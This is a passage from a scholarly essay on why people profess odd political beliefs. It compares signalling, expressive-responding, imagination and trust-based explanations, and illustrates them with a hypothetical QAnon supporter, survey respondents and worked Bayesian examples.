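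Suppose the group's friendship is worth 10 to a man who means to stay and 4 to a man who only wants a favour, and that other people's ridicule is a loss of 6 to either of them. The loyal man gains 4 by making the claim, while the opportunist would lose 2, so only the loyal man makes it. If the loss from ridicule were only 2, both men would make the claim and listeners would learn nothing from it. If it were 12, neither would make it. *Maynard Smith revisited*, a paper on how signalling evolves, mentions an experiment with blue jays in which honesty lasted when signalling was burdensome and disappeared when it was not. A signal can also stay honest because it is physically impossible to fake, as with a big lion's roar, which a small lion cannot produce.

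In *Signalling, commitment, and strategic absurdities*, Williams suggests that groups adopt beliefs that look absurd to everyone else as a way of signalling commitment. Outsiders think less of someone who professes such a belief, so he has fewer other groups to turn to and his own group can rely on him more. A reasonable belief would not show this commitment, because it would attract reasonable outsiders and people could profess it without being ridiculed. On this account the absurdity is useful to the group, which would explain why pointing it out so rarely changes believers' minds.

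The content of a claim may hardly matter to whether it signals group membership. *The origin and function of arbitrary signals* sets out an economic model in which two groups disagree and people want their peers' approval. In this model, a false statement can signal membership even if it is unrelated to the disagreement, as long as others use it the same way.

An absurd belief shows commitment only if the ridicule it attracts hurts the believer. A man who lives entirely among fellow believers faces little ridicule, so his belief is weaker evidence of his commitment. Williams's explanation fits George, who has to live among people who know that Biden is president, better than it fits an isolated village where everyone holds the same odd doctrine.

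Mus, Bor and Petersen (2022), in *Do conspiracy theories efficiently signal coalition membership?*, tested whether people treat a conspiracy theory as a clearer sign of group membership than an ordinary opinion. They showed American participants photographs of eight young men, four black and four white, each with a statement about the environment. Half of the men wanted more done to protect it and half wanted less. Some participants read ordinary justifications for these views and others read conspiratorial ones. After spending a minute listing countries, participants tried to match each statement to the man who had made it. Someone who sorts the speakers by their views will tend to confuse two men on the same side, so the mistakes show how participants sorted them.

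Participants sorted the men by their views on the environment. But in the first experiment, with 1,147 people, they did so no more strongly when the justifications were conspiratorial. In the second, with 1,195 people, only one side used conspiracy theories, and the size of the sorting effect rose from 0.15 to 0.21, which could easily have been chance.

The result is only mild evidence against the theory. When other people rated how conspiratorial the statements were, the conspiratorial ones averaged 5.35 and the ordinary ones 4.36, which is not a large difference. Each statement also began with the speaker's position on the environment, so participants did not need a conspiracy theory to tell which side he was on. Finally, the experiments did not measure how committed the speaker seemed, which is what Williams's claim is about.

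### Why believe it, when saying it would do?

People who make absurd claims face ridicule whether or not they believe them. George could therefore have won his friends' approval, and faced the same ridicule, by saying that Trump was president while knowing this was false.

Hanson argues that it is hard to say one thing and think another. If it were easy, he writes, people would keep accurate beliefs for private use and say whatever their friends liked, just as bikinis might be in fashion in the Arctic if people could wear a parka undetected underneath. In the Hear This Idea interview *Dan Williams on Political Misinformation, Self-Delusion, and Signalling*, Williams lists some of the difficulties. Liars have to remember which lies they have told and what other people think they believe, and they will probably feel inauthentic. Sincere people avoid these problems and are also more convincing.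 Wilkins (2018), in *Why Do Believers Believe Silly Things?*, argues that silly beliefs are honest signals because they are hard to fake.

Faking a belief is harder for a man who sees his fellow believers every day, and would have to act all day, than for one who posts under a false name once a week. Even so, people who privately opposed Stalin sometimes pretended to support him for years, with much more to lose than George. In politics, I think the better reason to expect sincerity is that people lose little by being wrong.

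The voter gains almost nothing from a correct private opinion about the tariff, so she has little reason to work at keeping one.

The philosophers who defend this view accept that professing a belief without holding it is sometimes enough to signal group membership. Funkhouser (2021), in *Evolutionary psychology, learning, and belief signaling*, asks whether a person could wear a red hat or lie instead. He expects beliefs to become signals only where nothing easier or more credible is available, and says that few beliefs do. Williams mentions a poll in which 62% of Democrats said they preferred a meteor that would wipe out humanity to Trump's re-election, and he doubts that more than a handful meant it. Levy, in *Showing our seams* (2018), finds Funkhouser's case persuasive but thinks he should have included states that fall short of full belief. Levy also thinks that people signal to themselves.

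It is also unclear whether anyone can believe something because it would be useful, since nobody can simply decide to believe that there is no beer in the fridge. Williams replies that social rewards influence belief unconsciously, and that people are often wrong about why they think what they do. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, people chose their favourite from a row of identical garments. A garment's position in the row affected whether people chose it, but they explained their choices by such things as texture.

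Williams accepts that people can talk themselves into a belief only if they can find plausible-sounding reasons for it, a limit he calls the rationalisation constraint. This is hard to reconcile with his account of absurd beliefs, in which more absurd beliefs signal commitment better, because they are also harder to justify. Part of his answer is that believers reward people who work out justifications for what the group wants to believe, so an individual does not have to invent his own. A belief that looks absurd to outsiders can then look well supported to members. But if it looks well supported to George, he may believe it because of the arguments and the people who made them, which is the trust explanation.

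### Can a hidden state be a signal?

Funkhouser argues that people detect each other's beliefs all the time, even though a belief can't be seen the way a peacock's tail can. They infer beliefs from words, faces and behaviour, an ability that psychologists call mindreading. A job candidate who believes in her own competence, for example, may impress an employer before he has seen any of her work. He is responding to what he thinks she believes, so her belief affects how he treats her.

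Funkhouser compares this to a car's indicator light, which signals that the driver intends to turn. That intention can itself signal something else. Similarly, George's words show what he believes, which in turn shows his loyalty.

This works only if listeners can sometimes tell whether a speaker means what he says. If George's friends respond the same way to anyone who says the right words, a pretender does as well as a believer. Funkhouser argues from evolutionary and design considerations and does not report experiments on how well people detect feigned loyalty. Without such evidence, it is hard to know how much pressure social rewards put on belief itself.

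### Does the reward explain the belief?

Even if a belief brings approval, the person may hold it for some other reason. *Explaining costly religious practices* points out that a signalling explanation assumes that people get different payoffs for different behaviour and that they shift towards behaviour with higher payoffs. The shift could come from natural selection, learning or deliberate choice. Showing that George's friends like him better for his belief establishes that the belief has a payoff, but not that the payoff is why he holds it.

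Funkhouser lists several ways a belief can become a signal. People may adopt a belief for its social effect, exaggerate one they already have, or display it more prominently. The group of people who hold the belief may also change until most of them are loyal. For example, if a party leader takes a side on some question, members who disagree may leave and outsiders who agree may join. The belief would then identify party members well, although nobody had changed their mind to please anyone.

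In the Hear This Idea interview, Williams suggests four features that would distinguish signalling beliefs from beliefs people hold because of the media they follow and the sources they trust. He thinks no single feature is enough, but that together they would make a strong case.

The theory predicts that a belief shaped by social rewards will be specific to the group, so that outsiders have little or no reason to share it, and that believers will advertise it widely. Both features are also consistent with the trust explanation, since people who rely on different sources will end up with different beliefs, and someone who really thinks that a secret war is going on has good reason to talk about it.

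Williams also expects signalling beliefs to have odd effects on thought and behaviour. If a belief is useful for its effect on other people, the believer has no need to work out what follows from it. He gives the example of religious people who believe that certain acts may send them to hell but commit them without much worry. This would explain why George could not say whether Trump was to blame for Afghanistan. But Van Leeuwen predicts the same thing from a separate attitude, and so does anyone who thinks George was insincere. Funkhouser insists that signalling beliefs are full beliefs and often affect how people vote and what they judge to be right. Williams and Funkhouser therefore seem to expect somewhat different behaviour from the same kind of believer.

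The remaining feature is the most useful for telling the theories apart. Williams expects signalling beliefs to be most common among people with the strongest incentive to prove their loyalty, such as those with low status in the group. If George believes because he trusts his sources, how strongly he believes should depend on how much he hears from them and how far he trusts them. The trust explanation therefore predicts that a newcomer who has heard little of the group's case but badly wants to belong will believe weakly, while Williams's predicts strong belief. Williams also suggests that such beliefs may be more common among men, on the grounds that men care more about groups and women more about one-to-one relationships, but men and women might differ in their politics for many other reasons.

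A more direct test would be to change the reward and keep the information the same. Someone might move to a town where his old opinions embarrass his new friends, but keep reading the same websites and trusting them as much as before. If social reward was sustaining his beliefs, they should weaken even though he has heard no new argument against them.

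## The view that many stated beliefs are not held

Williams and Funkhouser explain why someone might sincerely hold an odd belief, but the person may not hold it at all. Lying is the obvious explanation, but in *Being a Believer*, Schulz and Scheller (2024) give reasons to think that most people who make wild political claims are not lying. A liar tries to say what his listener will find credible, and if caught, he has to retract the lie or cover it with another. In 2016 Antonio Sabàto Jr., who later ran for Congress as a Republican, told ABC News that Barack Obama was a Muslim. When this bewildered the interviewers, he replied that he had a right to believe it and they had a right to disagree.

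He might have been lying only about what he believed. Schulz and Scheller doubt that so many people could keep up such a pretense, but people don't need to keep one up to tick a box in an anonymous survey.

### Belief in belief

Dennett uses "belief in belief" to mean the thought that it is good to believe something. People who find a claim hard to believe often find it easier to believe that they should believe it. For example, a child who has begun to doubt Santa Claus exists may still think she is supposed to believe in him, and so try to suppress the doubt.

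Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, applied this idea in a 2007 blog post to a parable by the astronomer Carl Sagan. A man says there is a dragon in his garage. His visitors want to see it, but he tells them it is invisible. They offer to listen for its breathing, and he says it makes no sound. They suggest measuring the carbon dioxide in the air, and he replies that the dragon does not breathe. Finally they propose throwing flour to reveal its outline, and he says flour passes through it.

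Sagan used the story of a man who claims to have a dragon in his garage to show how a bad hypothesis can escape every test. Yudkowsky focused more on the man, who knows before each test that it will not reveal a dragon. To know this, he must have an accurate picture of an ordinary garage and base his expectations on it. Yudkowsky concluded that the man believes in his belief in the dragon but does not expect to find one.

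The man would not describe himself this way. If he thinks it is good to believe in the dragon, admitting that he only wishes he believed in it would mean admitting that he falls short. Yudkowsky thinks Dennett oversimplifies the psychology, because the man need not think explicitly about the benefits of believing. He may just flinch from the idea of giving up his belief in the dragon, perhaps because people would laugh at him or because he likes being its discoverer.

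However, an excuse made in advance does not always show that the belief is missing. Someone who thinks the government is hiding a crime will expect officials to deny it, because his theory implies that they will. The dragon's owner, by contrast, made a claim that did not imply that dragons don't breathe, and he added this only when a test required it. The parable does not fit George well either, since he had no excuse ready when Klepper asked about Afghanistan.

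### Cheering and dressing alike

In his post *Professing and Cheering*, Yudkowsky describes a pagan woman on a panel about science and religion. She spent about five minutes explaining that the Earth began with a giant primordial cow, which licked a god into existence. She clearly knew how this sounded to scientists and seemed proud of it. She even explained why the land the Vikings lived in would have led them to imagine a primordial abyss.

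Yudkowsky decided that the woman was cheering for paganism, much as a football fan holds up a "Go Blues" banner without trying to prove anything. Belief in belief did not seem to explain her behaviour, because people who want to believe something usually work at convincing themselves. He also considered Dennett's suggestion that researchers should often study religious profession instead of religious belief. Students may profess in a similar way when they write a meaningless sentence about an author in a quiz because they have learned that it is expected. But someone who professes a creed to satisfy a priest tries to sound as if she means it, and this woman did not.

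This is one man's impression of a stranger, and nobody asked her what she meant. She might have seen the story as a myth with some symbolic truth, which would explain both her pride and her remark about the Vikings.

*Belief as Attire* (August 2007) is about the passion people bring to such statements. Yudkowsky doubts that merely wanting to believe something can produce strong feeling, but he thinks belonging to a group easily can. He borrows Hanson's comparison of beliefs to clothes and applies it to what Americans said about the September 11 hijackers. The hijackers presumably saw themselves as heroes, but saying so in an Alabama bar would have sounded like siding with them. The American thing to say was that they hated freedom.

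Yudkowsky counts belief as attire among the forms that are arguably not belief. But most people in that bar probably thought the hijackers hated freedom. A stated belief can signal group membership whether or not the person holds it, so Hanson could compare sincere beliefs to clothes too.

### Political talk as expression

In *Disagreement or Badmouthing*, the philosopher Michael Hannon extends the idea of cheering to much of politics, arguing that many political disagreements are not genuine. About one in seven Americans will say that Obama is the antichrist, and Hannon thinks most of them are probably expressing dislike. He calls the general view political expressivism. It would explain why fact-checking so often fails, since correcting a fact does not address the support or dislike a person is expressing.

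Hannon also relies on evidence about policy. The political scientist Lilliana Mason asked Americans about six issues, including immigration, abortion and gun control, and found that whether people called themselves liberal or conservative explained only a small part of their positions. Democrats and Republicans have come to dislike each other much more, while ordinary voters' positions have become barely more extreme. Hannon infers that loyalty to a team causes much of the hostility. That is reasonable as a claim about policy, but it does not show that people misstate their factual beliefs, since two people can want the same immigration law and still sincerely disagree about how many immigrants arrived last year.

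*How We Do Things with Surveys*, a draft from August 2025, applies the philosopher J. L. Austin's theory of speech acts to surveys. The theory distinguishes between the words people say, what they do by saying them, and the effects of saying them. A Republican who ticks "the economy is getting worse" may be reporting an opinion, supporting his party or annoying a researcher he thinks is biased, but in every case his answer adds one to a published total.

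The draft gives the example of a woman so keen to vote that she crashes her car while speeding to the polls and never gets there. If a survey asks whether she voted, she may say yes. She might take the question to be about her intentions, or think that "no" would give a false picture of her as a citizen. Her answer is false, but it may be a good guide to how much she cares about voting.

Some political scientists have called insincere survey answers good news for democracy. If Republicans know that the economy is growing under a Democrat but say otherwise in surveys, they can still vote on what they know. Malka and Adelman question this in *Expressive Survey Responding*. Someone loyal enough to misstate a fact in a survey may also be loyal enough to ignore it when voting, in which case we could predict little about their behavior from what they privately know.

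In *Constructing and Invoking Partisan Identities Through Narrative*, Tosta (2026) accepts that partisans express attitudes when they talk politics but denies that they express identities. Tosta holds that being a partisan depends partly on social relationships and shared practices, so it is not something already inside a person that talk can express. By repeating the group's stories, people "invoke" the identity and help to create it. If that is right, George's interview may have helped to make him a QAnon supporter as well as showing that he was one, but this leaves open whether he believed what he said.

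### Roy and the economy

Expressive responding means giving survey answers that are more partisan than one's underlying perceptions. The political scientist Matthew Graham illustrates its two main explanations with Roy, a hypothetical Republican taking a survey in 2024. Roy thinks President Biden has done a poor job. He has seen some signs that the economy is doing well, such as his sister easily finding work after a layoff, but he gives Biden no credit for this. When the survey asks about the economy, he says it is doing badly.

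Roy may be misreporting, that is, knowingly giving an answer he does not believe. He might want the published results to show that Republicans disapprove of Biden, or he might enjoy criticizing Biden.

The alternative is congenial inference. Roy has no stored opinion about the economy, so he forms one on the spot. The first thing that comes to mind is that Biden is bad at his job, and he infers that the economy must be bad too, without thinking of his sister. He means what he says, but he would have answered differently if he had searched his memory more evenly.

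Both explanations imply that surveys exaggerate how far party loyalty distorts what people notice and remember, since Roy did notice his sister's new job. But if he was misreporting, he knows that the economy is doing well, whereas if he was making a congenial inference, he may well reason the same way when he talks to a neighbour or decides how to vote. In that case, a survey that corrected for the inference would remove part of his actual political judgement.

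Hannon treats both as less than fully sincere, but this seems wrong for congenial inference. A man who guesses that a restaurant's desserts are bad because its soup was bad is sincere, even though he had no opinion about the desserts until someone asked. Levy gives the example of a survey question about whether Hillary Clinton gave uranium to Russia. Someone who has never heard the claim may say yes because it sounds like something she would do, or because he assumes there must be a reason for the question. He may have forgotten the idea a week later, so nobody should expect him to act on it.

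Bullock and Lenz (2019) reviewed the research in *Partisan Bias in Surveys* and concluded that partisan differences in answers to factual questions often do not reflect sincere, considered disagreement. They also found it difficult to establish what causes these differences.

### Imaginings mistaken for beliefs

Neither explanation fits someone who spends every evening on QAnon forums. He had his opinions long before anyone surveyed him, and he puts far more effort into them than cheering for his side requires. Several writers suggest that such people are imagining these things rather than believing them. Sebastian Dieguez compares many conspiracy theorists to fans who dress up as their favourite characters. Daniel Munro thinks that conspiracy theories, like cults, attract people with a fantasy of having secret knowledge. Marianna Ganapini stresses the story itself, which can seem plausible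 because of the assumptions behind it. On her account, Pizzagate appeals to people who already think that Democrats are depraved.

Dieguez and Ganapini hold that the person is unaware that he does not believe the story, while Munro thinks he usually is aware of this at some level. Levy doubts Munro's point about secrecy, because conspiracy theorists are eager to share what they have found, and their methods, such as looking for anagrams, are familiar from ordinary puzzles.

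Levy accepts that people sometimes mistake imaginings for beliefs, but thinks it happens less often than these writers suppose. Some reports are insincere. The blogger Scott Alexander joked that about 4% of people will say yes to any question, even one about whether lizardmen run the world. Levy expects that share to vary with the question and the people asked, and sometimes to be much higher.

Other reports express genuine beliefs that look strange because of their content. A pirate's map marked "30 paces from the big palm tree" is still a map, even though it is hard to follow. Similarly, someone can believe in evolution without seeing what is wrong with a claim that viruses change in order to achieve a goal. Boudry and Coyne made a similar point about the Trinity, and Levy extends it to people who believe that 5G masts are dangerous and leave the details to those they consider experts.

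A claim's oddity also does not show that nobody believes it. Before September 2001, the idea that 19 men would hijack four planes and bring down both towers of the World Trade Center would have seemed far-fetched to most people.

Levy counts a reported belief as a likely case of imagination only if the report is sincere, fairly stable and not merely a product of the question. The person must also often fail to act on the idea, or to revise it, when its implications are obvious to him. Belief in the Trinity doesn't meet this second requirement because it has few obvious implications for a layperson. Belief in Pizzagate can meet it, since anyone who really thought children were captive in a pizzeria had an obvious reason to try to free them, and hardly anyone tried.

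Levy argues that QAnon absorbed some of its followers so much, by setting them puzzles and casting them as heroes, that they forgot they were playing. Conspiracy theorists also treat the search for clues as a game. For example, they noticed that the letters of "Delta" and "Omicron", two Covid variants, can be rearranged to spell "media control". Children at a pretend picnic remember that they are pretending as soon as an adult bites the Playdough, but conspiracy theorists rarely get such a reminder, because their theories predict that the authorities will hide the evidence.

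Levy adds that the imagining usually has a real belief at its centre. A woman who says that the 2020 election was stolen may ask herself whether she really thinks so. She remembers that prosecutors charged several people with illegal voting, which is true, and returns, satisfied, to the larger story. Levy compares this to a medieval castle whose defenders farmed the open land, the bailey, and retreated to a fortified mound, the motte, when attacked.

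His account is less convincing about the people who stormed the US Capitol in January 2021. He says they mistook an imagining for a belief, and that this mistake helps explain why they accepted such serious consequences. But if an imagining can lead someone to do that, we can no longer tell imaginings from beliefs by whether people act on them. A simpler explanation is that they believed the election was stolen. Graham and Yair (2022) support this in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, which found that nearly all survey respondents who endorsed the claim seemed to believe it.

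### What should happen if accuracy pays

Suppose a survey pays Roy $1 for correctly answering whether the economy grew last year. He is 90% sure that it did, but saying that it shrank gives him satisfaction worth 50 cents. The honest answer is worth 90 cents to him on average. Saying that it shrank is worth 60 cents, from the 50 cents of satisfaction and a 10% chance of the dollar, so he should tell the truth. If he were only 60% sure, the payment would have to exceed $2.50 to make honesty worthwhile. A small payment could therefore fail to change his answer even though he was misreporting his belief.

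Congenial inference predicts a change in the same direction, because the money gives Roy a reason to think harder and remember his sister. A smaller partisan gap would therefore not show which explanation was right. Letting Roy say what he thinks of Biden before asking him about the economy would help distinguish them. If he was misreporting to show disapproval, he has now shown it and can answer honestly, but if he was reasoning from his opinion of Biden, he has no new reason to stop.

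The dragon's owner should refuse to bet on what the flour will show, or bet that it will show nothing. Someone absorbed in a conspiracy theory is harder to predict. She thinks she believes the theory, so she might take the bet and lose her money. Or the offer might end her absorption, as the bite of Playdough does. Levy suggests that open disbelief might work better on such people than rebuttal.

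A sincere believer should give the same answer with or without the payment, but the payment may lead him to say what he thinks the researcher wants to hear. Levy and the psychologist Robert Ross raised this worry with Hannon, who replied that the main studies mixed questions favouring each party and asked about matters with no obvious mainstream view. This defence is fair for questions about unemployment, but not for a question about who won the 2020 election, because Republicans know which answer a university would pay for.

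Hannon also suggests that some people turn down the money because their loyalty is sacred to them, so refusing it becomes a stronger cheer. This may be true of some people, but it also lets him count an unchanged answer as cheering. Bets on future events avoid part of the problem, because the researcher does not know the answer either. If George expected Trump to sign the next act of Congress, he should have been happy to bet $100 on it.

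## The view that most stated beliefs are sincere and rest on trust

Van Leeuwen contrasts believing that the supermarket closes at 9 p.m. with believing that the faithful will have eternal life, and thinks people may take very different attitudes to these two ideas. But the ideas also differ in how easily anyone can check them. A shopper who arrives at 9:10 will find out whether the supermarket has closed, while no living person can check whether the faithful have eternal life. Sommer argues in *In the Mind or in the World?* that this difference in evidence can explain much of what led Abelson, Sperber and Van Leeuwen to propose two kinds of belief. On his view, someone can believe in eternal life in the same way she believes the supermarket is shut, even though evidence about eternal life is much harder to get.

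### Where the evidence is

Sommer calls evidence local when the believer can examine it herself and non-local when she can't. He builds on psychology from the 1950s. Egon Brunswik had urged psychologists to study people's environments as well as their minds. Bruner, Goodnow and Austin had suggested that concepts might differ in the cues people use to apply them, even if the mental process of classifying is always the same. For example, someone sorting fruit can see which ones are yellow but has to cut them open to find out which have stones. That difference doesn't make "yellow" and "has a stone" two kinds of concept.

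Sommer places beliefs on a continuum, with deduction at the most local end. If all the guests are vegetarians and Tom is a guest, then Tom is a vegetarian, and anyone who accepts the premises needs no further evidence. Perception is a little less local. A wet street is good evidence of rain, but a street-cleaning truck may have wet it. Further along are beliefs that the philosopher Jerry Fodor called isotropic, meaning that almost anything a person knows could be relevant to them. For example, whether a tax cut helped the economy depends on wages, interest rates, foreign demand and what would have happened without the cut. Nobody has examined all of that, so people should be less sure about the tax cut's effect than about a deduction like the one about Tom.

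This resembles Abelson's distinction between testable and distal beliefs, but Abelson thought people hold distal beliefs for what they get out of them. Sommer thinks locality can explain the differences without a second type of belief.

People also pass on conclusions without the evidence or reasoning behind them, which James March and Herbert Simon called "uncertainty absorption" in 1958. Suppose a statistical office decides whether to count people who have given up looking for work, interviews a sample of households, and estimates that unemployment is 4.2%, with a small margin of error. A newspaper prints only the 4.2%. A reader tells her brother that unemployment is low, and he tells a colleague that the economy is fine. The colleague is now confident of this but has never heard of the sample or the margin of error. If someone objects that the figure leaves out people who have given up,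 he cannot tell whether this matters, because he does not know that his opinion depends on the figure. As Sommer points out, nobody can conclusively refute a belief if the believer is unaware of his own reasons for it.

Non-local evidence would explain why people disagree more about politics than about what is in the fridge. A nurse who sees crowded wards and an accountant who sees rising health budgets may disagree about whether hospitals have enough money, even though both have reasoned well from what they have seen. The nurse may also reasonably keep her view after losing an argument, because her opponent has answered only the evidence she could think of. She takes her belief to rest on much more than that, and the experts she trusts may have a reply.

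Inaction has a similar explanation, because the cues to act on a belief can be as remote as the evidence for it. People see an empty carton and remember to buy milk, but little in an ordinary day reminds them that God approves of charity. The call to prayer may have reminded the Marrakech shopkeepers, but a lack of reminders would not explain the timing in Gilkes's churches.

According to Levy, Sommer accepts that locality cannot easily explain why people draw so few inferences from some beliefs, or why they think different words suit different beliefs. Levy thinks Sommer concedes too much about inference. If people fail to act on a belief because nothing reminds them of it, they will fail to reason from it for the same reason.

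### Deferring with all the evidence in view

In a 2026 commentary on Sommer's article, Levy agrees that there is only one kind of belief, but he thinks locality plays a small part in the explanation and the main factor is deference, or believing something because a trusted source says so. People often defer because the evidence is out of reach, so it is hard to tell whether locality or deference explains their behaviour. Levy therefore looks for cases in which people have all the evidence and should defer anyway. One example is a mathematical proof, where everything needed to check it is on the page, but most readers still have to take a mathematician's word that it is valid.

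His main example is the Monty Hall problem. A contestant chooses one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the other doors, always one without the prize, and then lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times in three, because the first choice is wrong two times in three and the prize is then behind the remaining door. Most people think that switching makes no difference. When Marilyn vos Savant argued for switching in *Parade* magazine, readers sent over 10,000 letters mocking her, some of them from people with doctorates in mathematics. The letter writers had all the evidence, but they would have done better to believe her.

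So people can have good reason to defer even when the evidence is local. But the example gives less support to the claim that people resist evidence because they defer. The letter writers rejected a sound argument because their own intuition was strong, and would have accepted it if they had deferred more. Local evidence could also have settled the matter. Anyone who doubts vos Savant can play the game 100 times with a friend and three playing cards, and should find that switching wins about 67 times. Nobody can test a tax cut this way, which supports Sommer's view that locality matters.

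Levy is more convincing about what people should do once they have deferred to experts. He thinks a non-expert should change her mind only if she gets strong evidence that the experts' consensus has changed, that it was never what she thought, or that her experts are unreliable. A clever argument from an acquaintance is not such evidence, because she can reason that the experts would already have taken it into account if it were sound. Levy compares this to a principle from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, roughly "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now."

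This is good reasoning only if her sources would have told her. If they leave out news that embarrasses their side, her not having heard something is no evidence that it is false. But she may have no way to find out that they do this.

Levy also corrects Sommer's picture of experts as people who can see all the evidence. An economist has not interviewed the households she studies, and she relies on theories and methods she learned from other people. Levy thinks that part of becoming an expert is learning whom to defer to.

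### Knowing the sentence but not what follows from it

Deference can explain why people resist evidence, but someone who trusts her source completely should still act on what it tells her. Levy suggests that people often fail to act on such beliefs because the content is "impoverished", meaning that it has few connections to their other beliefs.

Many people believe in evolution because a teacher told them about it, and know little more than that all life descended from a common ancestor. Levy cites Andrew Shtulman's finding that even people with some college education in evolution tend to reason in ways that conflict with it. They sincerely believe in evolution, but because evolution is hard to understand, their belief has little effect beyond what they say. Levy finds the same in morality. Someone may be convinced that all people are equal but unsure what this requires of her, and may act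 against it without noticing.

Levy (2024), in *There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes*, applies this idea to religion. He argues that when religious people don't act or reason as believers would, the explanation in many cases, though far from all, is the content of the belief rather than their attitude to it. Barrett and Keil's listeners, who remembered God helping people one at a time, seem to be a good example. They could sincerely believe that God attends to everyone at once but have no idea what this would be like, and so remember him acting as a human would. The Itza' Maya are harder to explain this way. If they believe that some humans turn into animals, they don't need theology to wonder whether their pork was once a person, though they may think this happens too rarely to worry about.

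If people fail to use a belief only because they don't see what follows from it, telling them should help. Klepper told George that Trump was to blame for Afghanistan, which seemed to follow from Trump's being in charge. George first answered no, and later said the matter was beyond him. The later remark is what we would expect if other people had told him that Trump was still president but not how the secret presidency worked. But if he had only lacked those details, he would more naturally have said at first that he didn't know.

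Levy does not extend this explanation to Pizzagate, whose implications were obvious.

### Two voters and the unemployment rate

Suppose Ruth, who reads a newspaper, and Carl, who listens to a radio host, disagree about whether unemployment fell last year. Before they hear anything, both think a rise and a fall are equally likely. Each thinks their own source is right about such things 90% of the time and the other's is no better than a coin toss. The newspaper then reports a fall, and the host reports a rise.

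Ruth and Carl both hear the two reports. By Bayes' rule, Ruth should multiply her even odds by 0.9/0.1 for the newspaper and by 0.5/0.5 for the host, which gives odds of 9 to 1, so she is 90% sure that unemployment fell. Carl does the same calculation with the ratios swapped and is 90% sure that it rose. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning, and they would disagree even if neither wanted to please anyone.

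Carl then tells Ruth about his cousin, who cannot find work. Suppose that unemployment is 5% if Carl is right and 4% if Ruth is. The cousin is then 1.25 times as likely to be out of work if Carl is right, so Ruth's odds should fall from 9 to 1 to 7.2 to 1, and her confidence from 90% to 88%. This gives the cousin's case about the right weight, though Carl may feel that she has ignored him. But if her newspaper announced that it had misread the figures and unemployment had risen, she should become 90% sure of a rise.

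Disagreement can also make people trust each other's sources less. Suppose Ruth at first thought the host was equally likely to be as reliable as her newspaper or to be just guessing. Two independent sources that are each right 90% of the time will contradict each other only 18% of the time, whereas a source that guesses at random will contradict the newspaper half the time. So when the host contradicts the newspaper, Ruth's estimate of the chance that he is reliable should fall from 50% to about 26%. If he contradicts it again on another question, her estimate should fall to about 11%. By the same reasoning, Carl could come to distrust the newspaper.

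A small initial difference in whom Ruth and Carl trusted could therefore grow large even if neither reasons with any bias. But the calculation doesn't explain why Ruth trusted the newspaper and Carl trusted the host to begin with. They might have done so out of loyalty to a group.

### Why people trust different sources

Levy answers that people defer to those who seem competent and seem to share their values, and that politicians on their own side appear to do both. Considering values makes sense because a source who wants what the listener wants has less reason to mislead him. If Carl suspects that the newspaper's editors would say anything to defeat his party, and he cannot check their figures, he has a reason to doubt them.

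However, shared values are not always a sign of honesty. If Ruth's party is in office, its politicians want her to think that unemployment fell, whether or not it did, so she should be more careful with them on this question than on most others. If she trusts them just as much on it, her trust looks more like loyalty.

Chance also affects whom people trust, because they can only compare ideas with the people they meet. *Response to Commentators*, Levy's reply to critics of his book *Bad Beliefs*, gives the example of an ordinary conservative who dismisses climate change. Her friends dismiss it too, as do the politicians and news sources she follows, and she has good reason to think that those politicians and news sources hear from real experts. Levy considers her belief rational. He expects that she would be less confident if fewer people around her agreed, or if someone she regarded as both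 expert and trustworthy disagreed.

The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Williams both object that the people in such a network do not form their views independently, which can make their agreement much weaker evidence. If ten friends agree after each making up their own mind, and each is right 60% of the time, the odds that they are right are about 58 to 1. If all ten are repeating one website that is right 60% of the time, the odds are only 1.5 to 1. Levy replies that people rarely repeat things blindly. They consider whether a claim is plausible and whether its source is competent and well-meaning, so each person adds some evidence. That is true, but ten friends with similar opinions will find the same claims plausible, so the tenth is unlikely to catch a mistake that the other nine missed.

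Williams also argues that social incentives explain why people are especially irrational about subjects such as politics. Levy answers that people think just as superficially about everything else, and that we notice it in politics because we pay more attention there. He points to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand how things work. But superficial thinking alone would not divide people's mistakes along party lines. Supporters of different parties would also have to trust different sources, and they might do so because of social rewards.

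Both accounts predict that people are most often wrong where mistakes do them little immediate harm, so finding this pattern would not help decide between them. Williams thinks people in these situations have little incentive to be accurate, while Levy thinks they get no sign that they have gone wrong.

Williams points out that, on Levy's view, an ordinary person may be rational to believe in white supremacy if their society's authorities endorse it and most people go along with it. Levy accepts this uncomfortable consequence. He argues that oppression can even produce evidence that seems to justify it, as when a society crowds poor people into slums and then observes that they are dirty. Williams adds that Levy seems committed to calling dissenters such as Mary Wollstonecraft irrational, because she rejected the elite consensus of her time that women were intellectually inferior to men.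 Levy replies that orthodox opinion rationally carried less weight for her than for most women because she was in a rare position.

He also draws on the philosopher Charles Mills, who argued that segregation allowed black Americans to test ideas about their oppression with people they had good reason to trust. White women found this harder because patriarchal ideology kept them apart from one another. If Mills is right, people's circumstances can determine which ideas they are able to test, whatever their loyalties.

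Sommer's other work suggests where loyalty could influence belief. Sommer (2024), in *Cognitive Processes and Judgmental Strategies in Belief Updating*, separates updating a belief, which he takes to be fast, unconscious and roughly in line with Bayes' rule, from evaluating evidence. Rutgers University's account of the theory quotes his example of someone who badly wants to go on a picnic but cannot keep believing that it isn't raining. But he says desires can control a second type of belief processing.

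Carl may be unable to disbelieve a report he trusts, but he can choose to turn on the radio instead of opening the newspaper. His beliefs could respond properly to everything he hears and still depend on what he or his friends would like to hear. Sommer would then be right that Carl has only one kind of belief, and Williams would be right that social rewards helped to shape it.

We could test whether Carl chose the host for his accuracy by seeing which source he relies on when a mistake would hurt him. Suppose he is about to put his savings into a business that will do well only if unemployment is low. If he checks the official figures first, he probably does not think the host is more accurate.

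Trust explains George's belief less easily than Ruth's or Carl's. Almost every source in the country said that Biden was president. To believe otherwise on Q's word, George had to trust an anonymous stranger more than all of them, even as Biden kept appearing in public as president. Past disagreements could have led him to distrust newspapers, but they would not explain why he trusted Q.

### What a belief tells other people

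*In the Physical World or the Social World?* (2026), another commentary on Sommer's article, links how social a belief is to how much it relies on non-local evidence. This link makes trust and social reward harder to separate because, as with George, people often want the approval of those they have to rely on.

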